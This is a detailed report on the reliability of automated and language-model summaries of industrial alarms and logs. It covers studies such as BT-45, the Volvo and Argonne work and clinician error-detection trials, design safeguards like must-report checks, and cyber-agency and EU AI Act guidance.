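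Reiter and colleagues print BT-45's text and the expert text for one scenario. While staff were trying to insert a line into a baby's vein, a skin sensor gave a blood oxygen reading of about 19 kilopascals, which was too high to be real. BT-45 correctly classified the reading as an artefact, but left it out because its rules gave artefacts low importance, as they reveal nothing about the baby's health. The experts included the reading, along with an equally odd carbon dioxide reading, and noted "several episodes of artefact" in a third signal. The right action was to adjust the monitoring equipment. The expert text gave readers good reason to do that, but BT-45's text mentioned only one smaller oxygen spike and no artefacts.

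The program was wrong to rank events by what they showed about the patient, because the staff had to decide what to do, including fixing the sensors. Each step that led it to leave out the reading is still easy to defend: the reading was false, a false reading is no reason to treat a baby, and a summary should leave out what doesn't matter.

Reiter and colleagues saw no easy remedy. If the baby had needed treatment, omitting the sensor trouble would have been correct. BT-45 would first have to determine whether the staff should attend to the baby or to the equipment, which is itself a diagnosis. A language model instructed to report only what affects a machine's health would face the same problem with the unreliable vibration sensor on compressor K-101.

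The omission was visible in one place, where BT-45 wrote that the baby's oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and shortly afterwards that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Staff complained that this made no sense, because the text had skipped the rise in between. An alert reader could have inferred from the contradiction that something was missing. A language model might well write "oxygen varied between 8 and 9", which reads better but gives the reader no sign of the omission.

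### When the facts are there but the decision is worse

Missing facts don't explain BT-45's poor result on temperature. In one of those scenarios, BT-45 gave the baby's core and skin temperatures separately and reported the fall in skin temperature in a new paragraph. The experts put them together, writing that the baby was "warm centrally" while its skin temperature drifted down. The facts were nearly the same, but only the experts' version made the contrast obvious. When no action was needed, BT-45's texts again listed values and changes without an overview, and staff did worse with them than with the experts' texts.

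BT-45 could also mislead readers about when an event happened. When staff needed several attempts to insert a line, it gave the time of the first. If the first attempt had been at 13:53 and the third had succeeded at 14:08, the text would have reported a successful insertion at 13:53. An engineer who read a similar sentence about a pump restart would look for the restart's effects in the wrong part of the log.

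Reiter and colleagues then compared which events the two kinds of text mentioned. The overlap was low, averaging 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But BT-45's scores were no closer to the experts' in scenarios where the texts overlapped more. With 24 scenarios, only a strong relationship would have shown up. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about event recall, since a summary that mentions more of the events an expert would may not lead to better decisions.

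### Eight testers at Volvo Cars

Ekström and colleagues tried the Volvo tool, which splits a log and merges the partial summaries, on five real test failures. For each failure, one tester with summaries and another without had up to an hour to find the fault. Two of the eight testers took part twice, once in each condition. Afterwards, the testers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that combines several ratings into an overall score.

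| Median rating (0–100) | With summaries | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall load | 63 | 58.5 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

With summaries, the median tester was less frustrated, but overall load was slightly higher and effort more than doubled. The trial itself may have caused part of these increases, because testers with summaries had to read one for each log and comment on its quality before they started on the fault. There were five sessions with summaries and five without, so any of these differences could also be due to which testers got which faults.

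A trial this small can't show whether the summaries improved the diagnoses. If four of the five testers with summaries had found the fault, and three of the five without them, the difference would have been one person. The equal performance ratings don't show this either, since people who miss a fault may not know they missed it.

The testers also relied little on the summaries. Most read them at the start and never went back, several opened the log first, and some needed a reminder that the summaries existed. The trial is therefore better evidence of how a new tool fits into an old routine than of what happens when an operator trusts a summary. Testers who generated a new summary after filtering the log found it more useful than the first, which suggests that summaries help more once the operator has narrowed down the problem.

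### A better alarm display

Operators can do better when a display reorganises alarms. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, tested the usual alarm list and an alarm tracker with 24 certified operators at a simulated plant. The tracker placed an icon and a short description for each alarm along a timeline. With the tracker and a set strategy of going through the alarms by equipment area, operators responded to more events and made fewer false responses than with the list.

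This is good evidence because the participants were real operators and the researchers measured what they did. However, the benefit came from the display and the strategy together, so a plant that installed only the display might gain less. The tracker also kept a separate entry for each alarm, whereas a written summary that merges or drops alarms could lose signals an operator would have found on the timeline.

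### Faster action on AI advice, with less understanding

The experiment with 92 people at a simulated formaldehyde plant also tested an AI adviser that used a model of the plant to detect a fault, predict the next ten minutes and recommend steps. The adviser was not a language model. One group had written procedures on screen, and another had the same procedures plus the adviser.

The adviser made people much faster in the two easier scenarios. The average time before they switched a faulty valve to manual control fell from 276 seconds to 107 in the first and from 267 to 63 in the second. In the hardest scenario, the difference could have been due to chance. As at Volvo, frustration was lower with the AI, but overall workload was about the same.

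Researchers also tested participants' understanding of the situation during the task, and those with the adviser did worse. Operators who follow advice without working out the problem may be poorly prepared when the advice is wrong. But the comparison was not quite fair. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that some of the adviser group's questions were about the advice, and that their first question could come in the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many other participants. A questionnaire after each scenario found no significant difference in awareness.

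Any convenient aid may somewhat reduce its users' understanding. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared paper procedures with on-screen ones, neither using AI, among 46 people. Those with paper understood the situation slightly better.

Amazu and colleagues found that many participants ignored the adviser in favour of the procedures, and some turned to it only when they ran short of time. Others skipped crucial steps while following it and failed to solve the problem. When the advice seemed to contradict the procedures, participants became confused and tended to stop using the adviser. Most participants were chemical engineering students, and experienced operators might have handled the conflict better.

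Operators are likely to treat a summary with the same mixture of neglect and reliance. The risk is greatest when they are short of time, because they are then most inclined to use the summary and least able to check it.

### Do readers notice what is missing?

The Volvo testers thought a bad summary would do little harm. One said that if the summary was no use, "I need to do my job anyway", and another called it a "win-win". A tester who always reads the log does lose only the minutes spent on the summary. But some testers worried that it could mislead less experienced colleagues.

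Their argument assumes that a reader can recognise a bad summary, but Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that when a summary omits a fact, there is nothing in the text to check.

The best recent evidence on whether people notice such errors comes from doctors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors checked AI draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

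*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the doctors found about a quarter to a third of both omissions and wrong statements. Unlike the LLM judges, they were no worse at finding omissions than at finding wrong statements. But if plant operators performed like these doctors, they would still miss most omissions.

Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload, so the doctors' opinions did not indicate a problem. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations* (Lindberg and Christiansson, 2026) cites a similar mismatch from experiments by Peng and colleagues on memory and visual illusions. With AI help, the confidence of the more skilled participants rose from 64% to 75%, while their accuracy went from 74% to 73%. The participants were students doing laboratory tasks, so the figures don't apply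 to a control room, but they show that a user's confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

### Checking the source, and what it costs

Access to the source data seems to help operators notice what a summary omits, but they may still miss much of it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, a figure the paper calls an optimistic upper bound. This is higher than the rate among the doctors in Biro's study, but the tasks were different, so access to the source may not explain the whole difference.

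Access to the source also helps only if people use it. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a search engine with and without AI summaries of the results. They clicked on slightly fewer results when they had summaries, and the summaries didn't significantly improve their confidence or workload. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors who use AI to write notes, and found that 41% corrected nearly all of the notes and 16% corrected a tenth or less. The second group may have had better notes or may have checked less carefully, but the survey can't show which.

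Checking a summary can use up the time it saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that an AI draft saves about 20 seconds per reply, based on data from New York University. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. On those figures, the average saving is about four seconds per draft, and it disappears if staff spend more than about five seconds reading each draft they don't use. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations also found that drafts sometimes added editing work.

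How long it takes to check a summary of alarms depends on which error the operator is looking for. Suppose a summary describes nine of the 275 alarms raised in the 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, and an operator needs ten seconds to read each alarm. Looking up the nine would take 90 seconds and would reveal most invented claims and softened warnings. To find a critical alarm that the summary left out, the operator might have to read the other 266, which would take about 44 minutes.

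## Which designs keep critical signals in the summary?

An operator might need 44 minutes to search 266 alarms for one that a summary left out. Code can do the same search in a fraction of a second if engineers have specified which alarms matter. In a safer design, therefore, fixed rules choose the critical signals and a language model writes the text around them. The chosen signals form a must-report list, and code adds any that the model leaves out.

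### The must-report check

1. Code applies fixed rules to the diagnostic record and puts every matching entry on the must-report list, with its name, value, unit and severity.
2. The model receives the whole record and writes a summary.
3. Code looks for each listed item in the summary. An item passes only if a single sentence contains its name, value and severity.
4. Code compares every number in the summary with the record, along with the name and unit next to it.
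5. Code adds each listed item that did not pass, copied word for word from the record.
6. If a number doesn't match, or the check crashes or runs out of time, the operator gets the raw alarms instead of the summary.

The model does not choose, match or add the listed items. If the code works as intended, a listed alarm can be missing from the summary only when the matching step wrongly treats it as already present.

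Suppose the rules for compressor K-101 list every critical or high-severity alarm, every sensor fault that affects a listed measurement, and every automatic start of standby equipment. The list then includes five of the six entries, all except the filter.

| Must-report item | Model's summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature 112 °C, critical | "slightly warm" | fails: no name, value or severity |
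| Lubricating-oil pressure 1.1 bar, low, critical | absent | fails |
| Vibration 9.1 mm/s, high | "vibration is high" | fails: no value |
| One vibration sensor unreliable, medium | absent | fails |
| Standby oil pump started, event | "The standby oil pump started" | passes |

The summary passes the number check because its only number is part of the name K-101. A model can always pass that check by leaving figures out, so the matching step has to require them.

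The code then puts the four failed items at the top:

"Critical: bearing temperature 112 °C. Critical: lubricating-oil pressure 1.1 bar, low. High: vibration 9.1 mm/s. Medium: one vibration sensor unreliable. K-101 is slightly warm and vibration is high. The standby oil pump started. Filter pressure drop is high because of dust. No other faults."

The report now includes both critical signals, but it also keeps all the model's errors. It describes the bearing as being at a critical 112 °C in one sentence and "slightly warm" in another, and it still contains the invented dust and the false all-clear.

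A list of banned phrases would remove most of this. Before the matching step, code could delete any sentence that contains "slightly" or "no other faults", and any that contains "because of" when the record gives no cause. Only the sentence about the pump survives, and the corrected report is:

"Critical: bearing temperature 112 °C. Critical: lubricating-oil pressure 1.1 bar, low. High: vibration 9.1 mm/s. Medium: one vibration sensor unreliable. The standby oil pump started. 5 of 6 entries shown."

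The deletion also removed a true statement from the report about the high pressure drop across the filter. Code produces the count at the end, which at least shows the operator that an entry is missing.

Banning phrases is a crude method, since "Dust has raised the filter pressure drop" would get past this list. The check is therefore good at catching omissions and the softening of listed signals, but poor at catching invented statements that contain no numbers.

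### Where the check can fail

The rules catch only the problems engineers foresaw. Without the rule about sensor faults, the unreliable vibration sensor would be missing from the list, because its severity is only medium. BT-45, the hospital program, left out a faulty sensor for much the same reason.

Engineers can reduce the risk of omitting a critical alarm by starting with a list of every alarm type and requiring approval to remove any of them. The summary must report any alarm on the list, so a new or unfamiliar type would be included until an engineer had reviewed it. This takes many hours of engineering work and makes the reports long at first. It also doesn't help with a fault that raised no alarm, or with a dangerous combination of alarms that each look minor. The model may still detect such a combination, which is a good reason to give it the whole record and not just the listed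 alarms.

The matching step can miss an alarm that the model has paraphrased. "The bearing is running hot, at 112 degrees, and needs attention now" conveys the alarm well but fails the check, so the code adds the alarm again. A looser rule that accepted any sentence with the right name and value would also accept "bearing temperature is back to normal after a brief 112 °C". Strict matching is the better choice because a duplicate takes the operator only a few seconds to read, while accepting the wrong sentence could hide a failing bearing. But if most reports contain duplicates, operators may start to skip the repeated lines.

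Designers can avoid the matching problem by having the model refer to each alarm by a code, such as [A2]. A program then replaces the code with the alarm's name, value and severity. This makes matching exact, but the sentences are stiffer. The model can still add misleading words around the code, as in "[A2], which has since recovered", so designers still need other checks.

A long list can also recreate the alarm flood. If 5% of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, as the benchmark recommends, the list would have had about 14 items. At ten seconds each, an operator could have read them in 2 minutes 20 seconds. If half had been high priority, the list would have had 138 items and taken 23 minutes to read, about twice as long as the operators had.

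A rule that listed every severe alert would be useless on Company-X's gaming platform, where about 15% of the 300,000 alerts a day are labelled severe, or about 31 a minute.

Code can shorten the list by merging repeated alarms into one line with a count and applying the plant's suppression rules. Engineers must review these rules too, because each can hide a real signal. If the list is still too long, the report can show the most severe items and give the total. An operator who reads "15 of 138 must-report items shown" knows that the plant is in serious trouble and that the summary can't cover it all. If most alarms have the same priority label, the plant would do better to fix its alarm priorities before installing a language model.

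Engineers can test the check by taking 1,000 correct summaries, deleting or softening one listed item in each, and counting how many altered summaries pass. The alterations need to vary in wording because fixed code always returns the same result for the same sentence.

### How the alternatives compare

If a plant can select the critical signals by rule and describe them with code, it may not need a model for that part of the report. Other designs rely more on the model, and most address only one or two of the three types of error.

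| Design | Omission | Softening | Invention | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-report check | listed items | listed items | wrong numbers | no published error rate |
| Statistics computed first | partly | partly | little | events reported rose from 0–2% to 19–37% in dementia monitoring |
| Fixed templates | if the rules select the fact | yes | yes | decisions about as good as with graphs (BT-45) |
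| Separate diagnostic engine | little | little | invented diagnoses | one demonstration, no error rate |
| Fine-tuning | not shown | better advice | yes | reports with an unsupported claim fell from 10% to 2% on bearings |
| Links to source lines | only if code looks for unlinked lines | helps a reader who checks | partly | ratings of usefulness, not accuracy |
| Second model as checker | good on single facts, poor on long texts | little evidence | contradictions more than plausible additions | 10 of 11 omissions in short texts, 36.9% of flawed clinical notes |

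The figures come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the designs.

### Statistics and templates

Computing statistics first spares the model the arithmetic, but the models in the dementia-monitoring test still left out most of the events that the input flagged. Code that can flag an abnormal value can also put it on a must-report list, so the two methods work well together. The code can calculate the peak and make sure the summary includes it.

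A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[severity]: [name] [value] [unit], [state]". Code fills the gaps from the diagnostic record, so the summary can't understate a critical alarm or add a cause unless the template or the record is wrong. The summary can still omit a signal if the rules for selecting facts exclude it.

Templates suit alarms, which have a fixed structure, better than logs, whose wording keeps changing. Templates also can't link the start of the standby pump to the low oil pressure unless someone has written a rule for it. A sensible compromise is to use templates for the critical signals at the top of the report and a model for the explanation below, with a visible line between the two. The must-report check comes close to this, because it falls back on fixed wording whenever the model's wording fails.

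### Argonne's separate diagnostic engine

In Argonne's design, the fault detector PRO-AID makes the diagnosis and GPT-4 only explains it. Dave and colleagues developed the design with nuclear plants in mind and tested it on a loop that purifies liquid sodium.

Each of PRO-AID's physical equations has a residual, which is the mismatch between its two sides. Each fault disturbs a particular set of residuals, called its signature. The false 10 °C in sensor TC 117 disturbed R1, R2, R3, R5 and R6. Flow meter FT 103 also contributes to all five, so an operator who looked only for an instrument common to them could not tell which of the two had failed. PRO-AID could distinguish them because only a fault in TC 117 fits the whole pattern.

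A Python program sits between PRO-AID and GPT-4. It stores which faults, residuals and sensors belong together and selects what goes into GPT-4's context. The operator can ask for the current diagnosis, ask a question in plain English, or request an analysis of one sensor's readings.

GPT-4 is much less likely to invent a diagnosis because PRO-AID identifies the fault. An engineer can also check each step of the reasoning from the residuals to the fault. However, the diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the equations, and PRO-AID can't name a fault that nobody has modelled.

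The design does little to stop the model from leaving things out, and the published answers contain two possible examples. In one, the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, and GPT-4 listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. F6 was the diagnosis, so F5 is unaccounted for. The numbering may skip F5, but an operator couldn't tell from the answer.

In another answer, GPT-4 listed five instruments as "the unique set of sensors involved" in the five residuals. The lines just above it list four more sensors. Their labels suggest that they are virtual sensors, which are values that PRO-AID calculates where no instrument exists. GPT-4's statement doesn't match the record, though leaving out virtual sensors makes sense if the operator wants to inspect hardware. Code could have caught the discrepancies in both answers by comparing GPT-4's list with the stored one.

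The answers about single sensors are weaker because GPT-4 interprets the statistics itself. For TC 119, which was healthy, it wrote that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. For TC 117, it had treated a jump in the same statistic as a sign of a fault. Both conclusions were right, but the explanation for TC 119 gives an operator little reason to believe the conclusion.

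Dave and colleagues showed one artificial fault and a handful of answers, so nobody can derive an error rate from their work. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026) has a similar aim and shows how engineers can build known safeguards into industrial systems, including some that move from an online model to an offline one.

### Training a model to prefer faithful text

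In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) add automatically generated examples of bad reports to the good ones used in ordinary fine-tuning.

They first fine-tune a model on half of the training examples. For the other half, the software writes a deliberately unfaithful text for each record, one token at a time. Most tokens come from the fine-tuned model, which receives the record. At random points, the software instead takes a token from the original model, which doesn't receive it. The result is fluent text that drifts away from the record and towards what the model learned in its earlier training. The researchers then train the model to prefer the correct text by minimising:

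*loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])*

*p* is the probability the model assigns to a text for that record, and *p₀* is the probability it assigned before this stage. *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the good text becomes more likely than before and the bad text less likely.

This method scored up to 14% better than earlier ones on automatic measures of faithfulness, and human judges also preferred its texts. The tests used material such as web tables, restaurant data and news articles, so they don't show how well it would work on alarms.

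The method mainly targets invented details. In an example from Duong and colleagues, a record lists the treatment as "antibiotics" and a model writes "amoxicillin". Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic for pneumonia and might well be correct, but the record doesn't name it. The dust on K-101 is the same kind of error. To train a model against omissions, engineers could make the bad examples by deleting one critical alarm from each good report, which is easy when the alarms are on a list.

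Even a well-trained model gives no guarantee for any single report, so a plant would want the must-report check as well.

### Source links and second-model checks

With source links, the model cites a numbered record entry for each statement. Code can confirm that the entry exists and contains the stated value, and the operator can click to read the original. This makes softened wording easier to spot, because "slightly warm" would appear next to "112 °C, critical".

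A link can also make an invented claim more convincing. In "Filter pressure drop is high because of dust [5]", the link would lead to a real entry that confirms the pressure drop, and a hurried reader might assume that it confirms the dust too. To prevent this, the model would have to link each claim separately, which would leave the claim about dust without a link.

Following the links in a summary won't reveal an omitted alarm, but code can list every entry in the record that no statement links to. On K-101, that list would include the oil pressure and the unreliable vibration sensor. In a large alarm flood, it would also include hundreds of routine entries, so the plant would still need severity rules to sort them.

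Company-X's summaries already include references, but the engineers' high ratings of the summaries don't show whether each reference supports its claim. Ma and colleagues list verification and grounding in retrieved evidence among the common designs for log tools, but still consider faithful output for operators a priority for future work.

A second model can check the first one's summary, but its usefulness depends heavily on the question it is asked. Suppose the writing model omits a critical signal in 4% of cases where one is present. A checker that finds 36.9% of omissions, the better result on clinical notes, would reduce this to about 2.5%. That checker also has a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, so it would raise about 89 false flags a day for a service that writes one summary a minute. If a real critical event happens once a month, engineers would soon stop reading the flags.

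Second models did far better when they had to confirm one fact at a time in a short text, which makes them useful for the paraphrase problem. When the strict match fails, code could use a second model to check whether the summary conveys the item, and skip the duplicate if the model finds that it does. It would be safest to do this only for less severe items and always add the critical ones, so that the second model's mistakes can't leave them out.

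### What cyber agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the cyber agencies of the United States (CISA) and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough and models can give operators plausible but false information.

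A summary can determine which alarms an operator acts on, even though it doesn't formally decide anything. The guidance's list of risks includes operators missing critical safety information because the AI missed it. The guidance also warns that people may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

The guidance describes industrial networks in levels, from sensors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Control-room screens are at level 2, so using a language model to summarise live alarms there would go beyond the typical use. Summarising exported data for a maintenance engineer in an office would be well within it.

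Several of the recommendations from CISA and its partners match the must-report check. They advise owners to set thresholds for falling back to systems without AI, and the check falls back in this way when it shows the raw alarms. Owners should also measure how often the AI misses real problems and how its false alarms compare in number with real ones. They should log the AI's timestamped inputs and outputs, which would let an investigator tell whether an alarm was missing from the record or only from the summary. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor.

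The guidance also covers buying such tools. Vendors should report any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and owners should still be able to turn AI features off.

The guidance is voluntary. None of the nine agencies regulates nuclear or process safety, and each sector is left to adapt its own safety procedures. The guidance also notes that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

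### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on some of these systems, but not yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set later start dates for its rules on high-risk AI:

| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed areas, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
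| High-risk AI for public authorities, already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. For AI used as a safety component in machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, also by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems are subject to requirements on data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

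The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits the "critical infrastructure" category to safety components that help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A member state must also have formally identified the system's user as a critical entity. If compressor K-101 were at a gas storage site whose owner had that status, its alarm summaries could be covered. The same compressor and software at an oil refinery would not be covered in this category, because the draft excludes the oil sector.

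The draft also leaves out AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because other EU law covers nuclear matters. Components in the electrical part of a nuclear plant could still be in scope.

It is harder to decide whether an alarm summary counts as a safety component. The amended Act excludes AI that only assists users in ways unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A summary that an office engineer reads once a week would probably be excluded, but one that replaces the alarm list for a hazard with no automatic trip looks much more like a safety component.

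The draft makes a narrow distinction in its electricity grid examples. Software that detects unusual data patterns to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. Software that warns the control centre of a possible outage is not, if it is only one precaution among several. The European Commission reasons that a wrong warning from such a system would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed alarms, which are the greater danger in a summary.

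Providers can exempt a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as changing how data are presented. The draft does not allow this exemption for systems that sort data into "useful" and "less useful". In its example, software for visa files is exempt only if it does not filter out or hide documents. An alarm summary omits entries by design, so a system that writes one probably would not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm briefing, predicts that the exemptions will matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than a minor supporting task. It also notes that the draft excludes systems that are merely informational.

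The draft dates from May 2026, before the definition of a safety component was amended, so its examples could change. One example treats maintenance software for gas pipelines as outside the high-risk category, partly because the existing safety systems continue to work independently. A plant owner whose alarm list and automatic trips work without the summary could make a similar argument, which is a practical reason to keep the raw alarms available. Operators would also still have every alarm if the summary failed.
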